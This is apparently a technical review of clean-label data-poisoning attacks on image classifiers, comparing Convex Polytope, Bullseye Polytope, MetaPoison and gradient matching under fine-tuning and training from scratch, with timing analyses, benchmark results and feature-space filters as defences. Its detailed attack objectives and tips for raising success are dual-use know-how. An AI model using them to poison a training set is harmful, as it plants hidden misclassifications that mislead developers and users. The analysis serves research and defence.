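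End-to-end fine-tuning breaks the assumption behind even the exact-collision guarantee. The victim changes h as well as F, so two images with identical activations at some depth before training may have different ones afterwards. Collisions at five depths do not help if training changes the first block in a way that separates the images. In their conference slides, Aghakhani and colleagues accurately call the per-layer condition a "convex hull heuristic".

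The heuristic still has some mathematical support. A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies the activations that enter it, a(x), by a matrix of weights and adds constants. Suppose the poisons' incoming activations have the target's as their weighted average. If training replaces the layer's weights and constants by any new W′ and b′, then

W′a(x_t) + b′ = Σ_j c_j (W′a(x_p^(j)) + b′).

The match holds through any change to this one layer, up to the next non-linear step, if the layers before it stay the same. For example, suppose the target is at 2 and the poisons are at 1 and 3. If training sets the new weight to 4 and the constant to −8, the target moves to 0 and the poisons to −4 and 4, so the target is still their mean. A ReLU then turns the −4 into 0, which moves the poisons' mean to 2 and leaves the target at the edge of the hull instead of its centre.

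If all the layers change by a small amount, the average of the poisons' features still matches the target's features as long as the derivatives of those features also match on average. The derivative with respect to one layer's weights depends on the activations entering that layer and the rate at which its output affects the final features. Multi-layer crafting matches the activations on average at the points where the attacker cuts the network, but not at the layers inside a block. It also does not control the rates, which depend on the ReLU units that each image activates in later layers. The method therefore meets part of the condition for surviving a small amount of retraining, whereas a last-layer attack leaves the activations entering the earlier layers unconstrained.

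This argument requires the same weights at every depth. Bullseye Polytope meets this requirement because it sets every weight to 1/k. Convex Polytope allows different weights at each depth, so its separate averages need not combine into one that survives. This difference may give Bullseye Polytope an advantage against retrained victims in addition to the benefit of centring the target, although the Bullseye Polytope paper does not make this argument. One test would be to run the attack with a fixed set of unequal weights, first in the same order at every depth and then in a different order at each. If sharing the weights matters, the first version should succeed more often.

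### The cost of matching early layers

When a poison matches the target at an earlier layer, the victim can retrain more of the network above that layer without disturbing the match. But early matches are harder to obtain, because early activations contain more detail about the picture.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, measured this detail by trying to recover photographs from their activations. They adjusted random noise until its activations matched those of the original photograph, with a penalty that favoured natural-looking pictures. Several layers kept photographically accurate information, but later layers were more tolerant of changes to the picture. At the penultimate layer, five different reconstructions had practically equivalent activations. Two ordinary photographs therefore have to look much more alike to match in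 an early layer than in a late one.

Poisons contain carefully structured noise, which Mahendran and Vedaldi note can have effects that natural images are very unlikely to produce. Sabour and colleagues' experiments come closer to the attacker's problem because they added such noise, with a limit on how much each pixel could change. A limit of 10 steps out of 255 was enough for most layers, and they raised it only for layers near the input. In their example pictures, the limit was 5 steps for matching a fully connected layer near the output, 10 for the last pooling layer and 15 for the third convolutional layer. Matches were still closer in the higher layers than in the lower ones. A reconstruction from the third convolutional layer showed a mixture of the two photographs, even though the optimisation had targeted that layer.

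Sabour and colleagues saw little or no trace of the guide in the altered pictures, even when they allowed larger changes. In their tests, matching at an earlier layer made the noise more visible and the match poorer, but it did not make the picture look like the guide. An exact match in the first few layers would be a stricter requirement.

The polytope attacks require only that the poisons match the target on average, but this still constrains the pictures at the first convolution. Before its non-linear step, that layer is a linear function of the pixels, so its average output for the poisons equals its output for the average of the poison pictures. To match the target there, the average of the ship poisons must look like the target frog, except in details that the filters ignore.

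The pixel limit applies to that average as well. If every poison stays within 0.1 of its base image at each pixel, any weighted average of the poisons stays within 0.1 of the same average of the base images. Suppose a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.7 in the frog picture and averages 0.4 over the five ships. Bullseye Polytope can raise the average to at most 0.5, leaving a gap of 0.2. Convex Polytope can give more weight to the ships that are brighter at that pixel, but it must use the same weights for every other pixel.

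The limit is much less of an obstacle at the last layer. In tests on frozen extractors, Aghakhani and colleagues found that Bullseye's single-layer objective generally stopped changing once the limit exceeded 0.05. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.3 had almost no effect on success. The first-convolution argument suggests that the early-layer terms of a multi-layer objective would keep improving with a looser limit, since they depend more directly on how similar the images are.

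Retraining can change every representation of an image except its pixels. A poison with exactly the same pixels as the frog photograph would still collide with it after any amount of fine-tuning, but a careful labeller would label that copy a frog. Watermarking moves the poison partway towards such a copy by blending in the photograph, but the blend is visible.

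## What multi-layer crafting achieved and what it cost

Last-layer poisons almost never work against a victim who fine-tunes the whole network. Zhu and colleagues raised the success rate above 60% for some victims by crafting their Convex Polytope poisons across several layers. Aghakhani and colleagues then ran both polytope attacks in the same frog-and-ship test, using the code and substitute networks Zhu and colleagues had released.

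### Fifty frogs and eight victims

Both papers place five poisoned ship images among 500 fine-tuning images and craft them on the reduced set of 12 substitutes, which have the SENet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt29 and DPN92 architectures. The four victims with those architectures are gray-box, and the other four (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121) are black-box. Each set of poisons targets one frog image and is tested on all eight victims, so 50 frog images give 400 results for each attack.

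None of the victims is white-box, so the poisons have to survive both an unfamiliar network and retraining.

Zhu and colleagues also set a higher limit on poison optimisation, at 4,000 rounds, while Aghakhani and colleagues stopped at 1,500 because they had limited time and computing resources.

### Success rates

When Zhu and colleagues applied the convex-hull condition at several layers, the attacks succeeded for more than 60% of the 50 frogs (at least 31) against each of the four gray-box victims. GoogLeNet remained very difficult to attack.

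Aghakhani and colleagues report their results as gains over Convex Polytope. Averaged over the eight victims, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 18.25 percentage points more often with one dropout draw per round and 26.75 points more often with three, or 73 and 107 more successes among the 400 results. None of the attacks transferred to GoogLeNet. For each of the other victims, the gain was between 10 and 30 points with one draw and between 10 and 50 points with three.

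Aghakhani and colleagues write that Bullseye's advantage was greatest against black-box victims. Their averages suggest otherwise. They report gains of about 18 and 24 points for the three black-box victims other than GoogLeNet. If the gain on GoogLeNet was zero, simple arithmetic gives the average for the four gray-box victims:

| Victims | Gain with one draw | Gain with three draws |
|---|---|---|
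| All eight, as reported | 18.25 points | 26.75 points |
| MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, as reported | about 18 points | about 24 points |
| GoogLeNet | about 0 | about 0 |
| The four gray-box victims, by calculation | about 23 points | about 35 points |

Bullseye therefore gained more percentage points against familiar architectures. The original claim could still hold in relative terms, because a 24-point gain is a large increase if Convex Polytope rarely succeeded against the black-box victims.

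The calculated gain of about 35 points also means that Convex Polytope averaged at most about 65% against the gray-box victims in this test, since no attack can succeed more than 100% of the time. If it had matched the 2019 rates of over 60%, three-draw Bullseye would have succeeded on roughly 95% of the frogs or more. More likely, Convex Polytope did worse than in 2019 because it had only 1,500 rounds.

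More rounds might therefore have narrowed the gap between the two attacks. But Convex Polytope had already used about 12 times as much computing time as three-draw Bullseye, so an attacker with a fixed amount of time would do better with Bullseye. The test doesn't show which attack would be stronger if both ran until they stopped improving.

### Why GoogLeNet resisted

Both papers attribute the failure on GoogLeNet to its design. GoogLeNet's blocks run filters of several sizes side by side and join their outputs, while all four substitute architectures use shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is harder to find a change to the images that makes the polytope "survive end-to-end training" in such a different network.

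The other black-box results fit this explanation, because those victims resemble the substitutes more closely. ResNet18 is a smaller version of ResNet50. DenseNet121 partly resembles DPN92, which combines the connections of a ResNet with those of a DenseNet. MobileNetV2 also has shortcut connections. Success against these three networks is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a victim whose design isn't similar to any of the substitutes. The tests include no vision transformers, which many developers now use and which differ from the substitutes even more than GoogLeNet does.

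An unfamiliar architecture may not be enough on its own to stop the attack. Zhu and colleagues' last-layer poisons still transferred to unfamiliar architectures when the feature extractor stayed frozen. The obstacle may be more serious when the victim also retrains the extractor, because the poisons' features must then start roughly where the attacker wants them and also change during training as the attacker hopes.

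Neither paper reports a direct test of whether the attack failed on GoogLeNet because that architecture was missing from the substitutes. The test would have been easy to set up, since Zhu and colleagues had already trained three GoogLeNet substitutes for their experiments with frozen extractors. Adding them to the multi-layer attack would have made GoogLeNet a gray-box victim. If the attack then succeeded, the missing architecture would explain the original failure, and if it still failed, something about how GoogLeNet learns would be the more likely cause.

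### Photographs of cars

Aghakhani and colleagues also tried multi-layer poisons on targets other than frogs. They used photographs of 20 rotating cars, taken every 3 to 4 degrees through a full circle. They kept the 14 cars that the substitutes recognised with over 90% accuracy, reasoning that the rest would be easier to attack. They shrank the photographs from 376 × 250 pixels to 32 × 32, the size of CIFAR-10 images.

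As with frozen extractors, the poisons were centred on several photographs spaced evenly around the car. Against fine-tuned victims, using five photographs instead of one raised three-draw Bullseye's success on unseen angles by 12 points. The gain with frozen extractors was over 16 points, so most of the benefit remained when the victim retrained the network.

This test makes it less likely that multi-layer crafting works only on one kind of target. It also uses several photographs of each car, while the frog test measures success only on a single exact photograph. But it covers only 14 cars, and photographs of one car taken a few degrees apart are not independent trials. The pretraining and fine-tuning data still came from CIFAR-10.

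### How far the results generalise

The frog sample is small. If an attack succeeds on 60% of 50 targets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. That interval accounts only for the choice of frogs. The experiment used one victim network for each architecture, one set of fine-tuning images and the same five ships throughout, and changing any of these could also change the result.

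Both attacks faced the same frogs and victims, so the comparison between them is more precise than a single success rate. But the 400 results are not independent, because a frog that is easy to misclassify in one network will often be easy in the others too. In the extreme case where all eight victims always agreed, there would be only 50 independent results, and the gain of 26.75 points would represent about 13 frogs. A difference of that size would usually be hard to attribute to chance. The 8.5-point gain from using three dropout draws instead of one would represent about four frogs and is much less certain.

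The choice of classes may also have helped the attacker. Aghakhani and colleagues ran three-draw Bullseye on all 90 class pairs, with frozen extractors and five targets per pair. The attack had its highest success rate when it tried to get frogs classified as ships, succeeding in 35 of 40 results, and it never got ships classified as frogs. When airplane was the intended wrong class, the attack succeeded in only 59 of 360 results (16%) across targets from the other nine classes.

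These figures make the frog-to-ship pair look easier than it is. The same attack in the same setting succeeded only 47.25% of the time on the full set of 50 frogs, so the five frogs in the class comparison must have been unusually easy targets. The comparison still shows that success can vary greatly between classes, but neither paper repeats it with multi-layer poisons and retrained victims.

Both papers use the loose pixel limit of 0.1, and Aghakhani and colleagues concede that Bullseye adds noticeable noise at this limit. They found much less distortion at a limit of 0.03, and the attack still succeeded 33% of the time against frozen extractors. They report no multi-layer result at 0.03. The tighter limit could hurt multi-layer poisons more because they also have to match the target in the early layers.

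The substitutes and the victims' extractors also shared training images, which helped the attacker considerably against frozen networks. Neither paper tests end-to-end fine-tuning with substitutes and victims pretrained on separate data, which would more closely resemble an outsider attacking a company's private model.

### Which layers mattered

Zhu and colleagues compare poisons crafted at the last layer with poisons crafted at several layers, and the comparison shows that adding the earlier layers helped. Neither paper measures how much each layer contributed. Most of the benefit could come from one block in the middle of the network, or the attack could need all the blocks together.

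The comparison also doesn't show whether the earlier layers helped by adding variety, as Zhu and colleagues argue, or by preserving part of the poisons' arrangement while the weights change. Both explanations predict that adding layers would improve the attack.

Leaving out one layer at a time would show which layers the attack needs. A researcher could also replace the earlier-layer terms with the same number of last-layer terms from additional substitute networks. If the attack then worked equally well, variety would probably explain the improvement; otherwise, matching the early layers would matter in its own right. These tests would also help defenders who examine a network's activations choose which layers to check.

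If crafting poisons at two depths worked almost as well as at four, Convex Polytope would need only half as many searches for weights.

### Why Convex Polytope is slow

Zhu and colleagues expected Convex Polytope's repeated searches for weights to take much less computation than the changes to the images.

Aghakhani and colleagues found the opposite when they timed the code. In the last-layer attack with 18 substitutes, making five poisons for one target took about 17 hours, including about 15 hours for the weight search. They identify two slow operations in the search: checking whether each shift of the weights brings the poisons' average closer to the target, and then making the new weights non-negative with a sum of 1. Each operation is small, but the program repeats both thousands of times, and graphics cards are generally inefficient at long sequences of small calculations.

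Part of this running time comes from the implementation rather than the method. Aghakhani and colleagues say the program could, for example, perform the check only every few steps. They left the code unchanged to avoid weakening Convex Polytope in the comparison. The measured speed-ups therefore apply to the 2019 code, and a faster implementation of Convex Polytope would reduce them.

### Running times

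The following table gives the average number of minutes Aghakhani and colleagues needed to make the five poisons for one target on Nvidia Titan RTX graphics cards. The times exclude training the substitutes.

| Attack | Last layer only: 4,000 rounds, 18 substitutes | Several layers: 1,500 rounds, 12 substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Convex Polytope | 1,002 | 1,180 |
| Bullseye Polytope, one draw | 47 | 15 as printed, probably about 33 |
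| Bullseye Polytope, three draws | 88 | 98 |

The printed time of 15 minutes for Bullseye with one draw is probably a mistake. Aghakhani and colleagues write in the same sentence, and again in their conclusion, that Convex Polytope is 36 times slower than Bullseye. Convex Polytope took 1,180 minutes, so a factor of 36 gives about 33 minutes for Bullseye, whereas 15 minutes would make Convex Polytope 79 times slower. The three-draw time of 98 minutes also supports 33 minutes. Three draws should take at most about three times as long as one, and 98 is three times 33 but more than six times 15. In the last-layer test, three draws took 1.9 times as long as one, and five draws, at 141 minutes, took three times as long.

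The version of Bullseye that was 36 times faster than Convex Polytope had an 18.25-point gain in success rate, while the version with a 26.75-point gain was 12 times faster. Aghakhani and colleagues pair the figures correctly in their conference slides, which give 27% and 12 times, but the paper's conclusion places 26.75% beside a range of "10-36x", which could lead readers to match that gain with the wrong speed-up.

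The totals in the table hide how much more expensive each multi-layer round was, because the multi-layer attacks used fewer rounds and fewer substitutes. Dividing the time by both gives the number of seconds per substitute per round:

| Attack | Last layer only | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Convex Polytope | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| Bullseye Polytope, one draw | 0.04 | 0.11, assuming 33 minutes |
| Bullseye Polytope, three draws | 0.07 | 0.33 |

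By this measure, adding layers made Convex Polytope almost five times slower. The figure is rough because the two sets of substitutes differ. Only the last-layer set includes MobileNetV2, a lightweight network, so some of the slowdown may come from heavier networks in the multi-layer set. Bullseye also became slower per round, even though it has no weights to search for.

Still, the extra searches for weights probably account for most of the increase in Convex Polytope's time. In the multi-layer attack, single-draw Bullseye takes about 0.11 seconds to run a substitute and update the images. Convex Polytope does similar work, which leaves almost 3.8 of its 3.9 seconds for finding the weights and any related overhead.

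The number of searches fits this account. With 18 substitutes and 4,000 rounds, the last-layer attack performs 72,000 searches. The multi-layer attack performs the same number in 1,500 rounds if it uses 12 substitutes, each divided into four blocks. The running times are also close, at 1,002 minutes for the last-layer attack and 1,180 for the multi-layer attack. Searches at early layers can take longer because those layers have many more activations to compare.

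### An error in the released code

Zhu, Huang and colleagues announced on their code page in January 2020 that they had fixed a bug in the end-to-end attack. The program had not passed the end-to-end option to the function that makes the poisons, so anyone who ran the earlier code presumably made last-layer poisons without realising it and found that the attack almost always failed. Failed attempts to reproduce the multi-layer results with that code are therefore weak evidence against those results.

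The bug probably didn't affect the original experiments, since Zhu and colleagues found a large difference between last-layer and multi-layer poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues used the released code for their comparison, so it could have given Bullseye an unfair advantage, though their running times make this unlikely. Without the option, Convex Polytope should have taken roughly as long per substitute and round as in the last-layer test, but it took almost five times as long.

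### What the cost means for attackers and researchers

Neither method takes a prohibitive amount of computing for an attacker with one target. Convex Polytope took just under 20 hours on hardware that an individual could buy, and three-draw Bullseye took 98 minutes. Computing time therefore does little to protect a victim with a familiar architecture. To also cover unfamiliar designs such as GoogLeNet, an attacker might need to train and run more substitutes, which would add to the computing time.

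Crafting time is a bigger burden for researchers because they have to attack many targets to measure a success rate. At the measured speed, running the multi-layer Convex Polytope attack on all 50 frogs, one after another, would take about 41 days with 1,500 rounds and about 109 days with 4,000. Three-draw Bullseye would take about three and a half days for the same 50 frogs with 1,500 rounds.

Aghakhani and colleagues describe Convex Polytope's slowness as a serious bottleneck for research on defences, because anyone developing a defence has to repeat the attack under many settings. Long running times also limited their own experiments. Three-draw Bullseye takes 98 minutes per target, so testing it on five targets for each of the 90 class pairs would take about 31 days of computing. They ran that comparison only with frozen extractors, and even then limited each attack to 800 rounds.

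## Attacks that anticipate retraining, and tests by other researchers

An attacker who crafts poisons at several layers hopes that the target will still lie among them after the network changes. Other attackers predict how training on the poisons will change the network, regardless of where the poisons lie. MetaPoison does this by simulating a few steps of the victim's training, while gradient matching compares the weight changes that the poisons cause with the ones the attacker wants. Both methods were published in 2020 and can poison networks that start from random weights, where feature-space attacks usually fail.

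### Simulating the victim's training

Huang and colleagues, who developed MetaPoison, start from two nested problems. The victim looks for the weights that minimise the training loss, and the attacker looks for the poisons that make those weights misclassify the target:

X_p* = argmin_{X_p} L_adv(x_t, y_adv; θ*(X_p)), where θ*(X_p) = argmin_θ L_train(X_c ∪ X_p; θ).

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, X_p for the poisons and X_c for the clean training images. The attacker wants the network to classify the target as y_adv, such as ship, and L_adv is low when it does.

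To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to differentiate through a whole training run, which takes about 100,000 steps in this setting. MetaPoison uses two:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(X_c ∪ X_p; θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(X_c ∪ X_p; θ₁)

where α is the learning rate. The attacker then changes the poisons' pixels in the direction that lowers L_adv at θ₂.

For example, suppose a network outputs θx, where its single weight θ starts at 0, and a poison p has the label 1. With a loss of ½(θp − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.5, one training step moves θ to 0.5p. A target with the value 2 then gets the output 2 × 0.5p = p. The attacker can therefore calculate before training that adding 0.1 to the poison will add 0.1 to the target's output after this step.

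Two simulated training steps are usually too few to change the network's prediction. In one test with frog poisons and an airplane target, the simulated loss fell from about 9 to about 4, but the network misclassifies the target only when the loss is below zero. The poisons still worked because the victim's training repeats their small effect many times. Their success kept rising for up to 200 rounds of crafting, although the simulated loss levelled off after about 25. An attacker therefore can't tell from the simulation alone how strong the poisons are.

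Poisons that Huang and colleagues made with a single network were ineffective on new ones. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 networks at different stages of training, so that the poisons steer the victim toward the attacker's goal both early and late in training. Between updates to the poisons, each network trains for one more pass through the data, and it restarts from new random weights when it reaches the last stage. Without the restarts, average success in one test dropped from 60% to 51%. Simulating one training step instead of two also made the poisons weaker, but two to nine steps gave similar results.

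The method assumes that changes to the poisons that help the attack in a short training simulation will also help it in the full training run. It also requires the attacker to have clean images like the victim's, since the simulated steps train on them too.

Making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about 6 hours on one graphics card. Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, compared with 12,000 for feature collision in the AlexNet experiment. They conclude that the two methods need about the same amount of computation, excluding the one-time pretraining of the substitutes. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) give a higher estimate for Huang and colleagues' attack, equivalent to roughly 8,900 ordinary passes through the training set, because they include the clean images in every simulated step.

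### MetaPoison and feature collision under fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues compared MetaPoison with feature collision under end-to-end fine-tuning. They copied the AlexNet experiment as closely as they could, including the attacker's knowledge of the pretrained weights. MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. Feature collision had succeeded on about 60% of birds with 50 poisons, and it needed the watermark, which MetaPoison does not use.

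MetaPoison normally shifts an image's colours slightly and changes individual pixels. For this comparison, Huang and colleagues turned off the colour shift and kept their usual limit on pixel changes of 8 steps out of 255. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held feature collision to the same limit in their own AlexNet test, only 7% of attacks succeeded. The two tests used different networks and targets, so the gap is only a rough measure, but it is too wide for those differences alone to explain.

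This is good evidence that retraining every layer does not stop a white-box attacker who plans for it. The comparison does not include Convex Polytope or Bullseye Polytope, so it does not show whether MetaPoison is better than multi-layer crafting.

The attacker also had an advantage here, because the simulation started from the exact weights the victim would fine-tune. MetaPoison can work without that advantage. With 1% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 40% to 90% of the time against networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same setting.

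### Matching the target's gradient

A clean-label attacker can't add the frog to the training data with the label "ship", but they can make correctly labelled ships that have much the same effect on the weights. Gradient matching minimises

1 − cos(g_t, Σ_j g_j),

where g_t is the gradient of the loss on the target with the label "ship", and g_j is the gradient of the loss on poison j with its own correct label. Both gradients cover every weight in the network. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and negative when training on the poisons would push the target away from the ships. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the length of the gradients varies greatly during training.

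In the three-coordinate example from the AlexNet experiment, the gradients are proportional to the images. The plain poison (0.2, −1, 0) and the target (0, 1, 3) have a cosine of −0.31, so training on the poison protects the target. The watermarked poison (0.14, −0.4, 0.9) has a cosine of 0.73 with the target. Gradient matching directly optimises this alignment, which watermarking improved as a side effect.

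Feature-space attacks turn out to match one part of the gradient. For the classifier's weights W, the gradient from an image x is (p − y)φ(x)ᵀ, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y marks the label. The cosine between the target's gradient and a poison's is then

cos(p_t − y, p_j − y) × cos(φ(x_t), φ(x_p^(j))).

An exact feature collision makes both factors 1. If several poisons have the same prediction error, their gradients add up to that error times the sum of their feature vectors. Bullseye Polytope therefore also roughly matches the classifier's gradient when it places the mean of those vectors on the target. With a frozen extractor, only the classifier's weights change. When the victim trains every layer, last-layer poisons match the rest of the gradient only by chance.

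### What gradient matching assumes

Geiping and colleagues support the method with a proposition about gradient descent. Let g be the gradient over the whole training set, γ the angle between g and g_t, and M a limit on how quickly g_t can change as the weights move. A training step of size α then lowers the target's loss towards "ship" if

αM < cos γ × ‖g_t‖ / ‖g‖.

(The printed proposition inverts this ratio, but its proof has it as written here.) So the steps must be small and the angle less than 90 degrees. If this continues, training approaches a point where g_t is zero.

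The gradient g can reach zero without the network misclassifying the target, which weakens the guarantee. It also includes contributions from the clean images, which the attacker doesn't control, and clean frog images may push the target back towards its own class. The strongest assumption is that the angle stays below 90 degrees throughout training, because the attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of weights.

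Measurements on a ResNet-18 suggest that the alignment lasts. The average cosine stayed positive throughout training with poisoned data, but was positive only in an early phase with clean data. Without a pixel limit, a poison could be a copy of the target, which would match the target's gradient at any weights. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the limit prevents this ideal case but leaves some of the benefit.

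Random crops and flips had cut feature collision's success on AlexNet by about half, and they can also weaken gradient matching. Against victims who used them, gradient matching succeeded 32.5% of the time when the attacker ignored the crops and flips, but 91.25% of the time when the attacker applied similar ones while making the poisons.

The attacker needs only one pretrained network and the poisons, because the objective does not use the clean images. Geiping and colleagues could therefore attack ImageNet with public pretrained networks in under four hours of GPU time. They estimate MetaPoison would need more than 500 days. They altered 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 steps, and the attack worked in 80% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

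### The same test with feature-space objectives

Geiping and colleagues also tested the feature-collision and Bullseye objectives in their own attack program, with the same substitute network, crops and flips. The victims trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights, with 1% of the images poisoned. Each result is an average over ten random targets, with eight victim networks per target.

| Attack | Small six-layer network, 32-step limit | ResNet-18, 16-step limit |
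|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

MetaPoison ran in its own program, and with a 16-step limit on both networks because it did worse at 32.

Bullseye succeeded almost as often as gradient matching on the small network but almost never on the larger one. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' explanation that a high-capacity network can fit the poisons and still recognise the target. But the small network also had a looser pixel limit, and the margins of error are wide with only ten targets. Testing the small network with a pixel limit of 16 steps would separate the effect of network size from that of the limit.

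The test provides little evidence about fine-tuning. A white-box attacker would have the victim's starting weights, so the matched gradients should be well aligned at first. However, a pretrained network already recognises most ships, and an image it classifies with near certainty has a gradient close to zero. Cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length, so a poison's gradient could point in exactly the right direction and still hardly change the weights. By contrast, the network at first misclassifies a feature-space poison as a frog, so training makes a large correction.

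Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, take the length of the gradients into account, though their aim was to get new photographs of the target misclassified. Gradient matching had a 39.06% success rate on unseen pictures of a bird species. They multiply the cosine distance by the squared distance between the two gradients, and occasionally retrain the substitute model on the current poisons so that it reflects their effect so far. Their attack improved the success rate by 20.95% on average over four models and two data sets, mostly with victims who trained from scratch. The product is still zero whenever the gradients' directions match exactly, so their lengths affect it only while the directions differ.

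Chen and colleagues call an attacker "white-box" if the attacker knows the victim's architecture. The same attacker is called "gray-box" in the earlier papers, so Chen and colleagues' white-box results are not cases in which the attacker had the victim's weights.

### An independent benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests on frozen extractors are one half of a benchmark. In the other half, victims train from scratch with crops and flips. The attacker uses a single ResNet-18 to alter 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, under the same 8-step limit. The victims are a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11, with 100 trials for each.

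| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen, white-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 1.33% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 2.33% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | 26% | 32% |

The three feature-space attacks succeeded 4, 2 and 7 times in 300 CIFAR-10 trials with the victim network trained from scratch, which is too few to rank them. Gradient matching did clearly better, but its average combines success rates of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11.

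Geiping and colleagues ran their attack on the same benchmark and got a slightly higher average of 29.67%. When they made the poisons with two networks of each architecture, the success rate on VGG11 rose from 8% to 35%. As with the polytope attacks, adding an unfamiliar architecture to the substitutes makes it easier to attack.

Bullseye's drop from 85% to about 2% in the table can't be attributed to retraining alone, because the victims trained from scratch also had different weights from the attacker's network. That difference alone greatly weakens the attack. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested the released Bullseye poisons on another frozen ResNet-18, whose weights the attacker had not seen, only 10% of the attacks succeeded. On a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the rate was 3%. The two halves of the benchmark use different data sets and numbers of poisons, so the figures can't be subtracted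 from one another, but most of the drop appeared without any retraining.

A larger set of substitutes might therefore have changed the result. In a separate test with frozen extractors and 250 poisons, Schwarzschild and colleagues made feature-collision poisons with several architectures instead of one, and the black-box success rate rose from 17% to 69%.

### The TinyImageNet exception

Bullseye succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) on TinyImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the view that feature-space poisons cannot survive training from scratch. If the true success rate were about 2%, 11 successes would be far too many to be chance. Gradient matching succeeded in 8 trials, but a difference of three does not show that Bullseye is the stronger attack.

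Aghakhani and colleagues point to the larger images in TinyImageNet, which give the attacker more pixels to change. The victim may matter as much, because it was a VGG16 like the attacker's network, and comparable VGG16 networks classified only 59% of clean test images correctly. Targets that a network recognises poorly are generally easier to attack. The poisons also made up half the images in their class, compared with a tenth in CIFAR-10, because TinyImageNet has only 500 images per class. Feature collision succeeded only once against the same victim with the same number of poisons, so these conditions are not enough without the Bullseye objective.

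Attacking a ResNet on TinyImageNet, or attacking a VGG on CIFAR-10 with poisons made on a VGG, would help to find the cause, but the benchmark includes neither test.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark does not include end-to-end fine-tuning, so it can't show how well feature-space poisons work in that case. When the victim fine-tunes, it starts from weights that the attacker may know, as with a frozen extractor, but the poisons can change every layer, as in training from scratch. Fine-tuning is therefore not simply halfway between those two regimes. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks when they repeated the AlexNet experiment, but not for the polytope attacks.

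The benchmark may also not test multi-layer crafting. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not state how many layers they used for the Bullseye poisons, nor do Aghakhani and colleagues when they discuss the benchmark. The benchmark paper's formulas for feature collision and Convex Polytope contain a single feature extractor, which suggests that all the poisons were crafted on the last layer only. If so, the 2.33% from-scratch result is for the single-layer version of Bullseye, which Aghakhani and colleagues do not recommend when the extractor changes.

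### Vision transformers, CLIP and low-rank adapters

The Shafahi, Zhu, Aghakhani and Huang teams all ran their end-to-end experiments on convolutional networks they had pretrained on CIFAR-10. None of those experiments used a fine-tuned vision transformer, a model like CLIP or a network with LoRA adapters. CLIP and LoRA did not exist when MetaPoison and gradient matching came out. The 2025 tests by Xu and colleagues used frozen extractors or training from scratch. The success rates in these papers are therefore a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on a fine-tuned CLIP model, which could be more or less vulnerable.

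Some of the theory does carry over to LoRA. The trainable matrices that LoRA adds to a layer form a product BA. Developers usually start B at zero and A at random values. If G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for the layer, the gradient for B is GAᵀ, and the gradient for A is zero at first. For two images with full gradients G₁ and G₂, the average over random choices of A is

E⟨G₁Aᵀ, G₂Aᵀ⟩ = rσ²⟨G₁, G₂⟩,

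where ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, r is the rank and σ² is the variance of the entries of A. Poisons that push the full network in the attacker's direction would thus, on average, push the adapters in the same direction in the first step.

This calculation covers one step and ignores the pixel limit, so it gives a reason to test LoRA but doesn't show that the attack would succeed. With a low rank, a single random A could also differ a lot from the average. An attacker might compensate by using several random adapters while crafting the poisons, much as MetaPoison uses several random networks.

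### Whether full retraining protects the defender

Retraining every layer reasonably hinders last-layer poisons, particularly in a larger network whose starting weights the attacker does not know. But it protects poorly against attackers in general. Multi-layer poisons worked on most familiar architectures, and MetaPoison succeeded against fully fine-tuned networks by poisoning 0.05% of the data.

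Freezing the feature extractor is no safer against poisoning than fine-tuning it. Freezing makes the feature-space guarantee hold for a white-box attacker. MetaPoison also works on frozen features, where one poisoned dog image was enough to make a classifier mislabel each of ten fish images. Developers should therefore choose between freezing and fine-tuning based on accuracy and cost, and address poisoning separately.

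Monitoring training does little to help the victim detect poisoning. Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks on clean data, 72 on data with 0.5% of the images poisoned, and 72 on data with 5% poisoned. The training and validation accuracy curves looked the same in all three groups. Only the loss on the target image differed, and the victim doesn't know which image is the target.

### Filters that inspect features

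Besides Deep k-NN, Aghakhani and colleagues tested a filter that deletes the images in each class that lie farthest from the class average. Both tests used frozen extractors. Deep k-NN worked better, but both defences became less effective as the number of poisons grew. When Deep k-NN checked ten neighbours, it stopped every attack with five Bullseye poisons, but 26.5% of attacks with ten poisons succeeded. The victim had to check about 22 neighbours to stop nearly all of the ten-poison attacks. With 25 poisons, the class-average filter deleted 40% of the training set and lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%.

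These tests do not show how well the filters protect a network whose features will change. Part of the result should still apply if the victim filters the data before fine-tuning, because the features are then still those of the pretrained network, where a last-layer poison lies among the frogs. Multi-layer poisons could be harder to catch, because the attacker may have accepted a worse match at the last layer to get better matches at earlier layers.

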